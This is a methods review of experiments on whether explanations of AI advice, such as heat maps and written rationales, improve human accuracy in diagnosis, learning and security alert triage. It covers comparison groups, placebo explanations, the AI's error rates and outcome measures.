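# Do explanations of AI advice improve human performance? Controlled experiments in medical diagnosis, personalised learning and security analysis

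## What these experiments test

Research on explainable AI tries to make AI systems give the reasons for their outputs in a form people can use. Much of its appeal comes from the expectation that doctors, students and security analysts will work better with a system if they can see why it reached its answer. Since about 1990, researchers have tested this by giving some people advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one, then measuring which group does the job better.

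*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* describes one such experiment, which Jin, Fatehi and colleagues ran in Canada in 2021 and 2022. In it, 35 neurosurgeons and neurosurgical trainees graded gliomas, a family of brain tumours, from MRI scans. Each doctor viewed up to 25 scans and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The doctor first answered alone, then saw the AI's grade and could change the answer. Finally, the doctor saw a heat map, which used colour to mark the regions of the scan that had most influenced the AI, and gave a final answer.

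Average accuracy was 82.5% at the first step, 87.7% after the AI's grade and 88.5% after the heat map. Nearly all of the six-point gain came before doctors saw the map, so reporting only the first and last figures could make the result look like a success for explainable AI. The map added 0.8 points, or roughly one extra correct scan for every five doctors, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.35). After seeing it, doctors changed 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. One doctor wondered whether a coloured patch meant central necrosis, the dead tissue inside a tumour, then noticed a larger area of necrosis that the map had left blank and said, "I don't know, it's just confusing."

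The map may still be useful despite this result, because the doctors always saw it last, after committing to an answer twice. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people in that position may be reluctant to change their answer again.

### Advice, explanation and end task

In these experiments, an explanation is information given to the user about why an AI system produced a particular piece of advice. A statement that the system is right 88% of the time is not an explanation, because it describes the system in general. A confidence score is not one either, because it indicates how likely the advice is to be right but not why the system gave it. Both count as part of the advice. If only the people who get explanations also get confidence scores, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the scores.

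The end task is the job the person is there to do, such as diagnosing a patient, learning fractions or sorting security alerts. Understanding or liking the AI is a different outcome and a poor measure of performance on that task. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's trust and preferences failed to predict their performance.

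Three groups of participants matter:

- The unaided group does the task with no AI advice.
- The advice-only group sees the AI's answer, hint, recommendation or alert, with no explanation.
- The explanation group sees the same advice together with an explanation.

The added effect of the explanation is the explanation group's performance minus the advice-only group's. For the neurosurgeons, that is 88.5 minus 87.7, or 0.8. (The same neurosurgeons were tested in all three conditions in turn, so "group" is used loosely here.) Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) recommend this subtraction in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* and treat the performance of the unaided group and of the AI alone as context.

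An experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues illustrates why an unaided group is useful. They split 300 laypeople among three conditions (no AI, an AI prediction, and a prediction with an explanation) and two tasks, with 50 people in each combination. One task was to judge from census data whether someone had a high income, where the AI was right about 84% of the time. The other was to judge whether a criminal defendant had reoffended, where it was right about 69% of the time. On the income task, the AI's prediction raised accuracy above the unaided level, and adding an explanation, in the form of a short rule sufficient to produce the prediction, made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. The explanation added close to nothing on either task, but only the comparison with the unaided group shows that the prediction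 itself had no detectable benefit on the second.

Two kinds of mistake affect these averages: overreliance (following wrong AI advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct AI advice). An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so the average may barely change.

### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the AI's output. For an alert about a possible break-in to a company's network, it might show that the number of failed logins counted heavily and the time of day hardly at all. SHAP and LIME are common methods for computing these scores when the system is too complicated to interpret directly. A heat map, or saliency map, like the one the neurosurgeons saw, is a feature attribution drawn over an image.

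A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. For example, a learning platform might show a student that she would have moved to the next unit if she had answered two more questions correctly.

Other systems justify their advice by showing past cases similar to the present one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested this kind of explanation alongside a feature attribution. Participants said they understood the system less well when it showed them examples than when they used the Centor score, a short clinical checklist for strep throat. Such ratings don't measure how accurately people screened patients with the tool.

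Another type of explanation is the written rationale, which today usually comes from a large language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians worked through 20 patient cases with a language model's support. A diagnosis had to be specific to count as correct, so "metabolic toxicity" did not count when the full answer was manganese poisoning.

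Advice and explanation are usually easy to tell apart on the screen in medicine, but this is harder in tutoring, where the advice often explains the subject itself. Suppose a student keeps adding denominators when she adds fractions, and a tutoring system responds with a hint. "Find a common denominator first, because thirds and quarters are pieces of different sizes" teaches the subject. "You are seeing this hint because you added the denominators in your last two answers" explains why the system gave the hint. Only the second sentence is an explanation in the sense used here, though it probably teaches a little as well. An experiment on explanations has to give every student the first sentence and only some of them the second. If the comparison group gets neither, higher test scores in the other group may be due only to the teaching.

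Explaining a program's behaviour and teaching its subject have long overlapped. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes XPLAIN, an early program for advising on drug therapy, which prompted users for a patient's calcium level. A user who asked why learned that the program was checking for sensitivity to the drug before starting treatment. This answer explained the prompt and also showed a novice what a careful doctor checks.

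### Why an explanation might help

Someone who sees only an AI's answer, and disagrees with it, has little basis for deciding whether to defer to it or overrule it. An explanation should let her judge the AI's reasoning. If the reasoning makes no sense, she has caught an error. If it points to something she missed, she can follow advice she would otherwise have rejected. And if she can reuse the reasoning, she may do better on the next case without the AI.

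The neurosurgeons had a similar view. Jin and colleagues asked them when they would consult the map, and the most common choices were to build and calibrate trust in the AI, to verify its decisions, and when they doubted its prediction. Seven chose learning from the AI. The neurosurgeons were also more likely to want the explanation for a scan when the AI's grade contradicted their own.

Explanations of AI advice sometimes improve human performance. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified a tree species from a photograph of a single leaf, which most laypeople cannot do. Those who saw only the AI's answer did about as well as the AI, which suggests that they mostly copied it. Those who also saw explanations did better than both the advice-only group and the AI alone.

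*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the best account of when this should happen. It argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In its example, a person must decide whether a maze has any route from entrance to exit, and the AI says it does. Without an explanation, the person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also highlights its route, the person can trace it in seconds, accept the answer if the route is clear, and solve the maze themselves only if it runs through a wall. Some problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Even in the maze, a faulty route shows only that the AI's reason is bad, since another route may still exist.

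In most real tasks, an explanation gives people less help in checking the AI's answer. A heat map over a tumour shows which areas influenced the AI, but agreeing that those areas matter doesn't bring a doctor any closer to knowing the tumour's grade. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies, noting whether the explanation allowed checking and whether the person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. All five results where the explanation allowed checking passed this test. Of the other 24, 21 failed and three passed, but in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. This striking split supports the theory without really testing it, because the sorting relied on judgement and was done after the results were published. Passing also requires more than a positive added effect. An explanation that raises doctors' scores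 from 80% to 85% has helped them, but it fails the test if the AI alone scores 90%.

### Why it might do nothing, or harm

The most serious worry is that an explanation can persuade people whether or not the advice is right. This can raise their accuracy without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose people are choosing between two options, and an explanation makes them accept the AI's answer in ten more cases per hundred, regardless of whether it is correct. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they gain eight correct decisions and lose two, for a net gain of six. If the AI is right half the time, the net gain is zero.

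In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier successes mostly came from the first situation. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI and its explanations were right 75% of the time, and the AI alone did better still, at 87%. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments with 1,626 participants, on product reviews and law-school admission questions, choosing items on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, and explanations gave no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence.

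An explanation can do better than that only if the reasons behind wrong answers look different to the user from the reasons behind right ones, and often they don't. Jin and colleagues asked doctors to rate from 0 to 10 how closely each heat map matched their own judgement. One map behind a correct tumour grade averaged only 3.1, while another behind an incorrect grade averaged 6.7. A doctor who used the maps to decide when to trust the AI would have been wrong both times. These are two of four hand-picked illustrations, and the team questions the recorded grade of the second tumour. But the maps came from the most faithful of 16 methods the team had compared, so a misleading picture of how the AI worked is not the obvious cause. The doctors complained that the map showed a location but gave no reason.

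Explanations also take time and attention, which people may not want to give. About two thirds of the neurosurgeons wanted the explanation for fewer than three scans in ten, and five of the 35 never wanted it.

People who can rely on an AI's answer have less need to think, which can make it harder for them to learn from its explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary explanations often fail to build skill because they justify the AI's choice without addressing what the person was thinking. Contrastive explanations describe how the AI's choice differs from a prediction of what a person would probably choose. In an experiment with 628 people, they improved independent decision-making more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy. This comparison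 does not measure how much explanations add to advice alone, but it suggests that their benefit may depend on the kind of explanation, even when the advice is the same.

### Where the question came from

The idea that a computer should explain its advice goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned with rules collected from human specialists. The best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It explained a conclusion by translating the rules it had used into English. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a rule that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A doctor could read this rule and still not know why living there mattered. By the late 1980s, critics were calling it a myth that replaying a program's steps explains its answer.

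In one list of 15 abilities a diagnostic system might have, doctors ranked explaining its decisions first and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth. But wanting an explanation is weak evidence of benefiting from one. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) criticised the field for assuming since MYCIN that explanations were needed, without a theory of why people would use them.

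*An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* had already made the right comparison. One group of subjects worked on anaesthesia problems using a program that reasoned with probabilities and explained its results, while a control group used the same program without the explanations. *Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed this kind of work and found that well-designed explanations had improved both performance and learning. People used explanations when something looked wrong, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked a particular fact, but not when getting them took too much effort. Most of that evidence came from rule-based systems, whose explanations were based on reasons people had originally supplied, so it may not apply to a heat map computed from a neural network.

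Interest in explanations faded along with expert systems and returned in the 2010s with neural networks that even their builders could not interpret. New methods of explanation multiplied much faster than tests of them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that researchers were largely judging explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted that simplified tasks with laypeople and formal measures without human participants have their uses. But they wanted systems with a definite purpose to be tested with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses or students taking a test after a homework system had given them hints. Three years later, Davis and colleagues were still urging the field to judge explanations by whether people did the task better, rather than by how much they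 trusted the AI.

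## Choosing the groups to compare

Suppose an experiment on radiologists produces these invented results:

| Group | Scans classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% |
| Advice-only | 79% |
| Explanation | 80% |

The whole system raises radiologists' scores by 10 points, and the explanation contributes 1 of those points. Without the advice-only group, the researchers would have found only the 10-point gain, and many readers would have credited all of it to the explanation. The researchers would have found only the 1-point gain if they had left out the unaided group, and they could not have told whether the advice helped. If unaided radiologists had scored 85%, the system would have made them worse, even though the explanation still raised scores from 79% to 80%.

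Reporting the AI's own score on the same cases is also useful and takes no extra participants. Davis and colleagues point out that an explanation may help people significantly while the AI alone still does best, in which case it may make sense to automate the task.

The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues on income and reoffending is a good template for comparing three groups: people working unaided, people given AI advice, and people given advice with explanations. Each participant did 10 practice cases and 50 test cases, and learned after every case whether their answer was right. Each person got a different random sample of cases, so the AI's accuracy varied a little from person to person, but its average accuracy did not differ significantly between the advice-only and explanation groups (p = 0.90). On the income task, the explanation group did better than the unaided group (p < 0.001).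 Alufaisan and colleagues note that without an advice-only group, one could reasonably but wrongly have concluded from this result that explanations improve decisions.

When participants are scarce, the unaided group is the best one to drop. Davis and colleagues accept its absence from the leaf-identification experiment because nobody expected laypeople to name a tree from one leaf. The advice-only group is needed to calculate the effect that explanations add.

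### Estimating whether the explanation could help

Some experiments have almost no chance of finding an effect because participants already use nearly all the useful information in each case. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) check for this before anyone sees an explanation by comparing real people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how often each kind of evidence occurs with each outcome and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

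Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The steps below follow it, with invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. Define the task. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor can't be sure which. Here 40% of patients have it.
2. List the signals, meaning everything the doctor can see before deciding: the scan, the AI's answer and perhaps an explanation.
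3. List the actions and their payoffs. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds nothing scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5.
4. Work out the best score without any signals. Ordering a biopsy for everyone averages 0.4 and ordering none averages 0.5, so the best score is 0.5.
5. Work out the best score with the signals. Suppose the scans divide patients into two equal halves, with disease in 70% of one half and 10% of the other. The ideal decision-maker orders biopsies for the first half only and averages (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. The signals are therefore worth 0.1.
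6. Find out how much of that people already achieve. In a pilot with advice but no explanations, suppose doctors order biopsies for nine in ten of the high-risk patients and one in ten of the low-risk ones. They average 0.57, which leaves at most 0.03 for an explanation to add.

The answer at step 5 is the same with and without the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation that the software computes from the case and the AI's answer, provided the decision-maker can see both. Someone who could extract all the information from those two would learn nothing more from a heat map. Such explanations can therefore improve performance only when people fail to use some of that information.

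An explanation could help such people by presenting useful information in a form that is easier to use, or by prompting the doctor to look again at something in the scan. Guo and colleagues separate the two effects by giving the ideal decision-maker the doctors' decisions and the explanation, but not the scan. If the score rises from 0.57 to 0.58, the explanation accounts for 0.01 by itself, and doctors would have to get the other 0.02 from the scan. Because an explanation can help in the second way, Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that it must let people check the answer.

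In an example using hospital records, with heart dysfunction as the disease, the signals were worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best score without them. None of the four explanation types tested, including SHAP and LIME, supplied much information that the doctors' decisions lacked. These "decisions" came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so the example illustrates the method more than it tests doctors.

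The method also needs many cases with known outcomes. Every scan is unique, so a naive calculation lets the ideal decision-maker match each scan to its known outcome and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they held back. But grouping removes detail that people can still see, so a real person could in principle beat the "best achievable" score.

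### What the estimate says about two earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two published experiments, one in which explanations had seemed to work and one in which they hadn't.

In the first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with 80 people in each condition and 20 reviews per person. Unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, people who saw the AI's answer 61.9%, and people who also saw a heat map over the words that mattered most 72.5%. The heat map therefore added more than 10 percentage points, which is large for this field. According to the reanalysis, the decisions people made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the value available in the reviews, which left plenty of room for an effect this large.

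The other was the sentiment experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The advice-only group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the explanation groups also saw highlighted words. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, except for one type used on the book reviews. Adding explanations changed performance by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that running the estimate first would have predicted this failure.

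That is encouraging, but it comes from only two experiments, and their results were already known. In the deception study, Lai and Tan also showed some participants a fake heat map that highlighted words at random. In the reanalysis, the real map raised accuracy by 10 points over advice alone and the random one raised it by 7, which is hard to explain with an estimate of information.

Random highlighting gives no information about whether a review is fake. It most likely helped by making people follow the AI more often, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Telling people about that 87%, with no explanation, raised their accuracy to 74.6%, slightly above the result with the real heat map. (Bansal and colleagues list this 74.6% among earlier results for explanations, although the group that reached it saw none.) People followed the AI more often with the real map than with the random one,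 78.7% of the time against 73.4%, so the map's content seems to have had some effect. But most of the 10-point gain would probably disappear with a less accurate AI.

### Giving one group an empty explanation

The random heat map is a placebo, an explanation that looks real but contains no useful information. An advice-only group shows how people perform without an explanation, but people who get an explanation also have more to read, may pay closer attention and may feel that the advice has been justified. Adding a fourth group that gets the placebo lets researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all.

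In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used this design to teach people when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They divided 189 people into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on 10 imaginary households, choosing an age for each person to claim and then seeing the best age. One group saw nothing else. Another got empty explanations such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third got what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, for example that this person has a long lifespan, so they should file later to increase their monthly payments. Everyone then chose ages for 10 new households without help.

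| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations clearly did better than empty (placebo) ones, by 0.53 years (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was smaller, at 0.35 years, and was not significant (p = 0.073), though it was significant when measured by the bonus people earned for accuracy (p = 0.036). An experiment with only the placebo and actionable groups would have overstated the benefit of the explanations by about half. Experiments should therefore include both a placebo group and a group with no explanation.

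Shymanski and colleagues also report that no explanation and an empty explanation were statistically equivalent. But their test counted any difference under half a year as negligible, and even the actionable explanations beat no explanation by less than that. The researchers also wrote the actionable explanations themselves, partly as lessons about pensions, so the result may not carry over to AI-generated explanations.

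Different placebos have different effects. The empty sentences about pensions had little effect, and the random heat map raised accuracy. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions, and the control group saw maps computed without reference to that classifier. People did worse with these maps than with no explanation. Unlike an empty sentence, which only takes time to read, a random or mismatched map misinforms people about the AI. If people do better with the real explanation than with a misleading placebo, that may be because the placebo made them worse.

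For written rationales, one option is to show people the explanation of a different case, which keeps the style and length realistic. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of placebo, but its participants were language models, so its results may not hold for people. A mismatched rationale can contradict the reader's case, so it carries the same risk as a misleading map.

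### Revealing the advice and the explanation in stages

In a staged design like the one in the neurosurgeon study, participants answer again after each new piece of information. This needs far fewer people, because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones, and it shows when each answer changed.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested 27 students on visual grid puzzles with a missing panel, first without help, then after showing them the AI's answer, and again after adding an explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation, either a heat map or a written rationale, raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

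As in the study of neurosurgeons, a weakness of this design is that the explanation always comes last. In practice, a doctor would often see the AI's answer and its explanation together. A third look at a case might also change some of the doctors' answers by itself. Researchers could measure that effect by giving a random half of the cases a third look with no explanation.

Cohen and colleagues also ended each block of puzzles once a student had disagreed with the AI four times. This saved effort, but it meant that students did different numbers of puzzles and that disagreements were overrepresented in the sample.

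In two follow-up experiments, each person saw only one condition, with 20 people per group and an AI that was right on six of ten items. On harder visual puzzles, unaided people scored 24.6% and the groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the AI groups. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, the advice-only group scored 48.5% and the group with rationales from a language model scored 72.5%. The rationales therefore added 24 points, and the group that saw them also beat the AI's own 60%. Persuasion alone can't account for this gain, because people with rationales accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and also corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%).

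Groups of 20 are small, so the size of the effect needs to be confirmed in further experiments. The logic experiment also had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether the AI's advice helped participants who saw it without an explanation. Those participants did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time.

### Faults that spoil the comparison

In most faulty experiments, the comparison group differs from the explanation group in some way besides the explanation. A radiology trial of language-model advice, a study of a reinforcement-learning tutor and a phishing trial all have this problem.

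Differences in the accuracy of the advice are the easiest to overlook. Suppose people in both groups accept the AI's answer on 80% of cases, whether or not it is right, and get half of the rest right. If the AI is right 85% of the time for the explanation group and 80% for the advice-only group, the explanation group will score 4 points higher even if nobody reads the explanations. This happens easily with language models, because asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. Researchers can prevent it by generating each answer once, showing it to both groups and adding the explanation for only one of them.

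Even when the AI is equally accurate for every group, the groups may not receive the same advice. In the follow-up on visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% for everyone, but the heat maps came with one model's answers, the written rationales came with another's, and the advice-only group saw a mixture. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

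Sometimes the group that gets explanations also gets something else that the comparison group doesn't. If one group sees "This email is suspicious because the link doesn't match the sender" and the other sees no warning, the first group has received a verdict as well as a reason. The extra feature can be as small as a visual effect. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier chess experiment by Shymanski's team, most of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. People who got no explanations never had this interruption, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

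When the same people work under several conditions, the order of those conditions can affect the results. If everyone does the advice-only cases first, practice or fatigue can change how well they do on the explanation cases. In the staged experiment on visual puzzles, students who began with written rationales were right 43.1% of the time early on, compared with 20.0% for those who began with heat maps. With 27 students, that difference may be due to chance, but a gap that large could obscure any plausible effect of an explanation. Randomising the order keeps practice and fatigue from consistently favouring one condition. But people can still apply what an explanation taught them to later cases without one, so experiments on learning usually need separate groups.

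Studies in schools and companies often compare current users, who get explanations, with earlier users, who didn't. The two groups may have had different teachers or software versions, and a security team may have faced a different wave of attacks. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences. Davis and colleagues call random assignment the gold standard, and it works best when all groups take part over the same period.

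### A checklist for reading a methods section

- Find the group that saw the advice without an explanation. If there isn't one, the result is about the whole system.
- Look for the AI's accuracy in each group, and for a statement that the groups saw the same answers to the same cases.
- Compare the screenshots. Anything else that appears with the explanation, such as a verdict, a confidence score or a second chance to answer, is part of what the experiment tested.
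- Check who or what assigned people to groups, and the dates on which each group took part.
- If people worked under more than one condition, check whether the order varied.
- Check which two groups the main p-value compares. A paper may include an advice-only group and still base its headline on the comparison with unaided people.

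## Choosing the cases and measuring performance

Whether an explanation that makes people follow the AI more often helps or harms them depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy on the test cases, then:

accuracy = *a* × (share correct when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (share correct when the AI is wrong)

Suppose people who see only the AI's advice answer 90% of cases correctly when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. Suppose also that explanations make them follow the AI more often, which raises the first figure to 94% and lowers the second to 28%.

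| AI's accuracy | Advice-only group | Explanation group | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.8% | +0.8 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 70.0% | 67.6% | −2.4 |

The top left result, for example, is 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 40 = 80. The explanation helps only if the AI is right more than 75% of the time. This break-even point is the loss when the AI is wrong divided by the sum of that loss and the gain when the AI is right, or 12 / (12 + 4) = 0.75. Two teams could therefore test the same explanation on the same kind of people and publish opposite conclusions if one team's AI is right 80% of the time and the other's 60%.

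The follow-up on visual puzzles by Cohen and colleagues, with an AI that was right 60% of the time, comes close to a real example. People who saw a written rationale answered correctly 84.2% of the time when the AI was right and 16.2% when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's probability for each option scored 75.8% and 37.5%. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 57.0% with rationales and 60.5% with probabilities. If the AI had been right 76% of the time and people had answered correctly at the same rates in each case, rationales would have led by 67.9% to 66.6%. Neither lead is statistically reliable, but which group scores higher depends on the AI accuracy the experimenters chose.

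Accuracy alone also doesn't show how an explanation changes people's use of AI advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that two interventions can look equally effective even when one makes people override the AI more often and the other less often. For example, people might follow 90% of the correct advice and override 40% of the wrong advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. One explanation might raise the first share to 95%, and another might raise the second to 60%. Either would bring people's accuracy to 84%. If the AI's accuracy then drops to 60% on a new group of patients, people's accuracy would be 73% with the first explanation and 78% with the second. A paper should therefore report both shares as well as overall accuracy.

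### Setting the AI's error rate

Researchers often add extra AI errors to the test cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time and each person judges 20 cases drawn at random from those it will face in use, the average participant sees one error, too few to show much about how people handle errors. Adding errors is reasonable if researchers report the two shares separately, because a reader can then put the AI's real accuracy into the formula. The explanation that lowered performance by 2.4 points when the AI was right 60% of the time would raise it by 3.2 points at 95%.

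This correction assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way however often the AI fails. They may not, since someone who has just seen it give four wrong answers in ten has good reason to check the next one. Testing this assumption requires two error rates.

The AI's errors may also fall on the hardest cases. If people with advice score 40% on the cases the AI gets wrong, the advice may have misled them, or the cases may just be hard. If the unaided group scores 45% on the same cases, that would suggest the cases are hard, while a score of 80% would suggest the advice was misleading.

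Equal AI accuracy matters across types of case as well as across groups. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some people could see whether the two assessments agreed. The team chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, although agreement would normally be a sign that the advice is good. People who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more often. Written explanations raised people's accuracy, but mainly by making them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

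### Setting the share of real threats

In diagnosis and alert triage, the experimenter also decides how many patients are ill or how many alerts are real. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, tested how much this matters, using a simulated alert system called Cry Wolf. The analysis covered 51 people, mostly students with little security experience. Each judged 50 "impossible travel" alerts without seeing any explanations. These alerts report that someone has logged in from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them, and participants could escalate each one to a senior analyst or dismiss it. In one group, 25 of the alerts were real threats, while in the other only two were, which is closer to working life, where often more than 90% of alerts are false.

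| | 50% false alarms | 96% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of real threats escalated) | 84% | 98% |
| Specificity (share of false alarms dismissed) | 68% | 74% |
| Precision (share of escalated alerts that were real) | 75% | 17% |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

Most of the drop in precision comes from the smaller share of real threats rather than worse judgement. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only two real threats among 50 alerts, the first group would have escalated about 1.7 real threats and 15.4 false alarms, for a precision of 10%. An experiment that gave its explanation group a higher share of real threats would show a large gain in precision even if nobody read the explanations.

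The higher sensitivity in the second group is weak evidence that rare threats are easier to spot. It comes from 26 people judging two real alerts each, and Roden had designed one of those to be obvious. But in earlier work, people were more likely to miss malicious emails when they were rarer. The difference in time is also hard to interpret. Roden put a whole class of 20 students into the 50% group by mistake, which left the other group with more of the volunteers, who tended to work more slowly.

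Every case in Cry Wolf was an alert, so the system's accuracy and the share of real threats were the same number. A diagnostic AI can also miss disease, and two AIs with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill. One AI misses four of them and wrongly flags 16 healthy people, while another misses 18 and wrongly flags two. Both are right 80% of the time. If an explanation makes doctors follow the AI more closely, it will mostly lead to needless follow-up tests with the first AI and missed disease with the second. A paper should therefore report the share of patients who are ill and the AI's misses and false alarms, as well as its accuracy.

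Individual cases are worth checking too. Roden (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, later published the 73 alerts with two statistics borrowed from educational testing: difficulty, which measures how many people get a case right, and discrimination, which measures whether people who do well overall get it right more often than people who do badly. A case that everyone gets right, or that good and bad analysts get right equally often, adds reading time but doesn't help show which group performs better. A small pilot is enough to find the worst of these cases.

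### Choosing the outcome

| Measure | How to calculate it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers / all answers | Both kinds of error cost about the same, and neither outcome is rare |
| Sensitivity | Real cases found / all real cases | Missing a disease or an attack is the costly mistake |
| Specificity | Harmless cases cleared / all harmless cases | False alarms lead to needless treatment or use up analysts' time |
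| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | One outcome is rare, but both errors matter |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | Real cases are rare, and correctly clearing harmless ones is of little interest |
| Time | Minutes per case, including time spent reading the explanation | People have more cases than they can handle |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, frustration and similar demands | Two versions produce similar performance, and people will use them all day |
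| Test score | Correct answers on new problems without the AI | The end task is learning |

Suppose two analysts each receive 50 alerts, two of them real. The first dismisses them all. The second escalates both real threats and 12 false alarms, which is close to what a typical participant in Roden's 96% group did. The first analyst has an accuracy of 96% and the second only 76%, even though the first missed both threats. Balanced accuracy ranks the second analyst higher (87.5% against 50%), as does F1 (0.25 against 0). But F1 depends on precision, which changes with the share of real threats, so F1 scores from experiments with different shares can't be meaningfully compared.

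Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity together, because an explanation that makes people more cautious will raise sensitivity and lower specificity. That trade-off may be worthwhile when screening for a dangerous disease. Balanced accuracy gives the two measures equal weight, which is a judgement about how much each type of error matters, even if unstated. When researchers know roughly how much worse a missed tumour is than a needless biopsy, they can score each decision accordingly, as Guo and colleagues do with payoffs.

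Completion time is hard to interpret without accuracy. The fastest quarter of Roden's participants caught fewer real threats than the rest, and Roden suspected that some had rushed. A group that finishes sooner with explanations may have stopped checking the evidence. Workload ratings can miss differences that appear in completion times. Roden used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The group with more false alarms took over a third longer but rated the mental demand almost the same (5.69 against 5.64).

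### Overreliance, underreliance and changed answers

Researchers use "overreliance" for different quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten counted every case in which a person's final answer matched wrong advice. Another ten included only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI, and recorded whether the person then changed their answer.

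The gap between the two can be large. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, first alone and then with advice from an AI that gets 80 of them right.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first answer right | 60 | 12 |
| Doctor's first answer wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Answers changed to match the AI | 15 of the 20 | 3 of the 12 |
| Final answer right | 75 | 9 |

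Her overreliance is 11 out of 20 (55%) by the broader measure, because she ends up agreeing with the AI on 11 of its 20 errors. But she had made eight of those mistakes herself before seeing the advice. The narrower measure is 25%, because she gave up three of her 12 correct first answers for the AI's wrong ones. Her underreliance is 5 out of 80 (6%) by the broader measure and 5 out of 20 (25%) by the narrower one. Many papers instead report 100% minus each narrower measure. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that she corrects when the AI is right, here 15 out of 20. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong, here 9 out of 12.

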